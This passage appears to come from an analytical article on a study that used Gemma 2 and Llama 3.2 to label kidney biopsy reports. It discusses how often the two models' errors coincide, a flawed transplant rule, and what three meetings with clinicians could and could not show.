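The yes-or-no labels show the problem most clearly, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The numbers below follow from each model's score and how often both were right, leaving aside a few blank answers.

| Label | Both right | Models differ | Both wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex present | 379 | 9 | 12 | 3% |
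| Medulla present | 314 | 38 | 48 | 13% |
| Abnormal glomeruli | 240 | 110 | 50 | 17% |
| Transplant | 279 | 31 | 90 | 24% |

Comparing the models works tolerably for abnormal glomeruli, where they differ on more than two-thirds of the reports that at least one of them gets wrong. It mostly fails for transplants, where a clinician who checked all 31 disagreements would still leave 90 wrong labels. At the same rate, about 475 labels would be wrong across 2,111 reports.

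The rule for this label may have contributed to the errors. It sensibly treats any mention of rejection, even "no rejection", as a sign of a transplant. But it also counts any mention of infiltrating white blood cells, which can appear in an inflamed kidney that was not transplanted. Both models received the same rule, so they could have misapplied it in the same way. The reference labels could also be wrong, since the people who made them followed that rule too. A hand-written program got 339 of the 400 right, against 295 for Gemma 2 and 294 for Llama 3.2. The hospital's surgical records could presumably settle most cases without any model.

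Vijayaraghavan and colleagues suggest that combining several small models might make the results more reliable. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 already came from different companies, but that should help only a little. In the largest comparison by Kim and colleagues, sharing a company or a basic design each made two models' wrong answers coincide only 7 to 8 percentage points more often.

Adding more models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent on a multiple-choice test, while the best single model scored 91 per cent. The hospital would still need a blind check of randomly chosen labels.

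### How much three meetings achieved

The project shows that data scientists who are willing to do the reading themselves can build a working labelling system for a narrow kind of report with very little access to clinicians. It's much weaker evidence that three meetings were enough, because everyone worked with the same three. The results can't show whether one would have done as well, whether a fourth would have fixed the transplant rule, or whether the clinicians should have come in later, with harder cases to review. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues list the best use of contact with clinicians as a question for future research.

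The gains from the guidelines do not measure the clinicians' contribution either. The guidelines also drew on the Banff classification and on weeks of reading by the team, and the experiment compared the finished rules with no rules. The paper gives the number of meetings but not their length, so the total expert hours are unknown.

A team that repeated the project could measure how much each meeting helped without holding an extra one. It would save a copy of the guidelines before and after each meeting, then run the same model with every version on the same reports. If the score rose by ten points after the first meeting and by one after the third, the next project would have some idea of how many meetings to hold. The reference labels would have to come from clinicians who hadn't seen the models' answers, because labels made by the data scientists can't show whether they understood what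 the clinicians told them.
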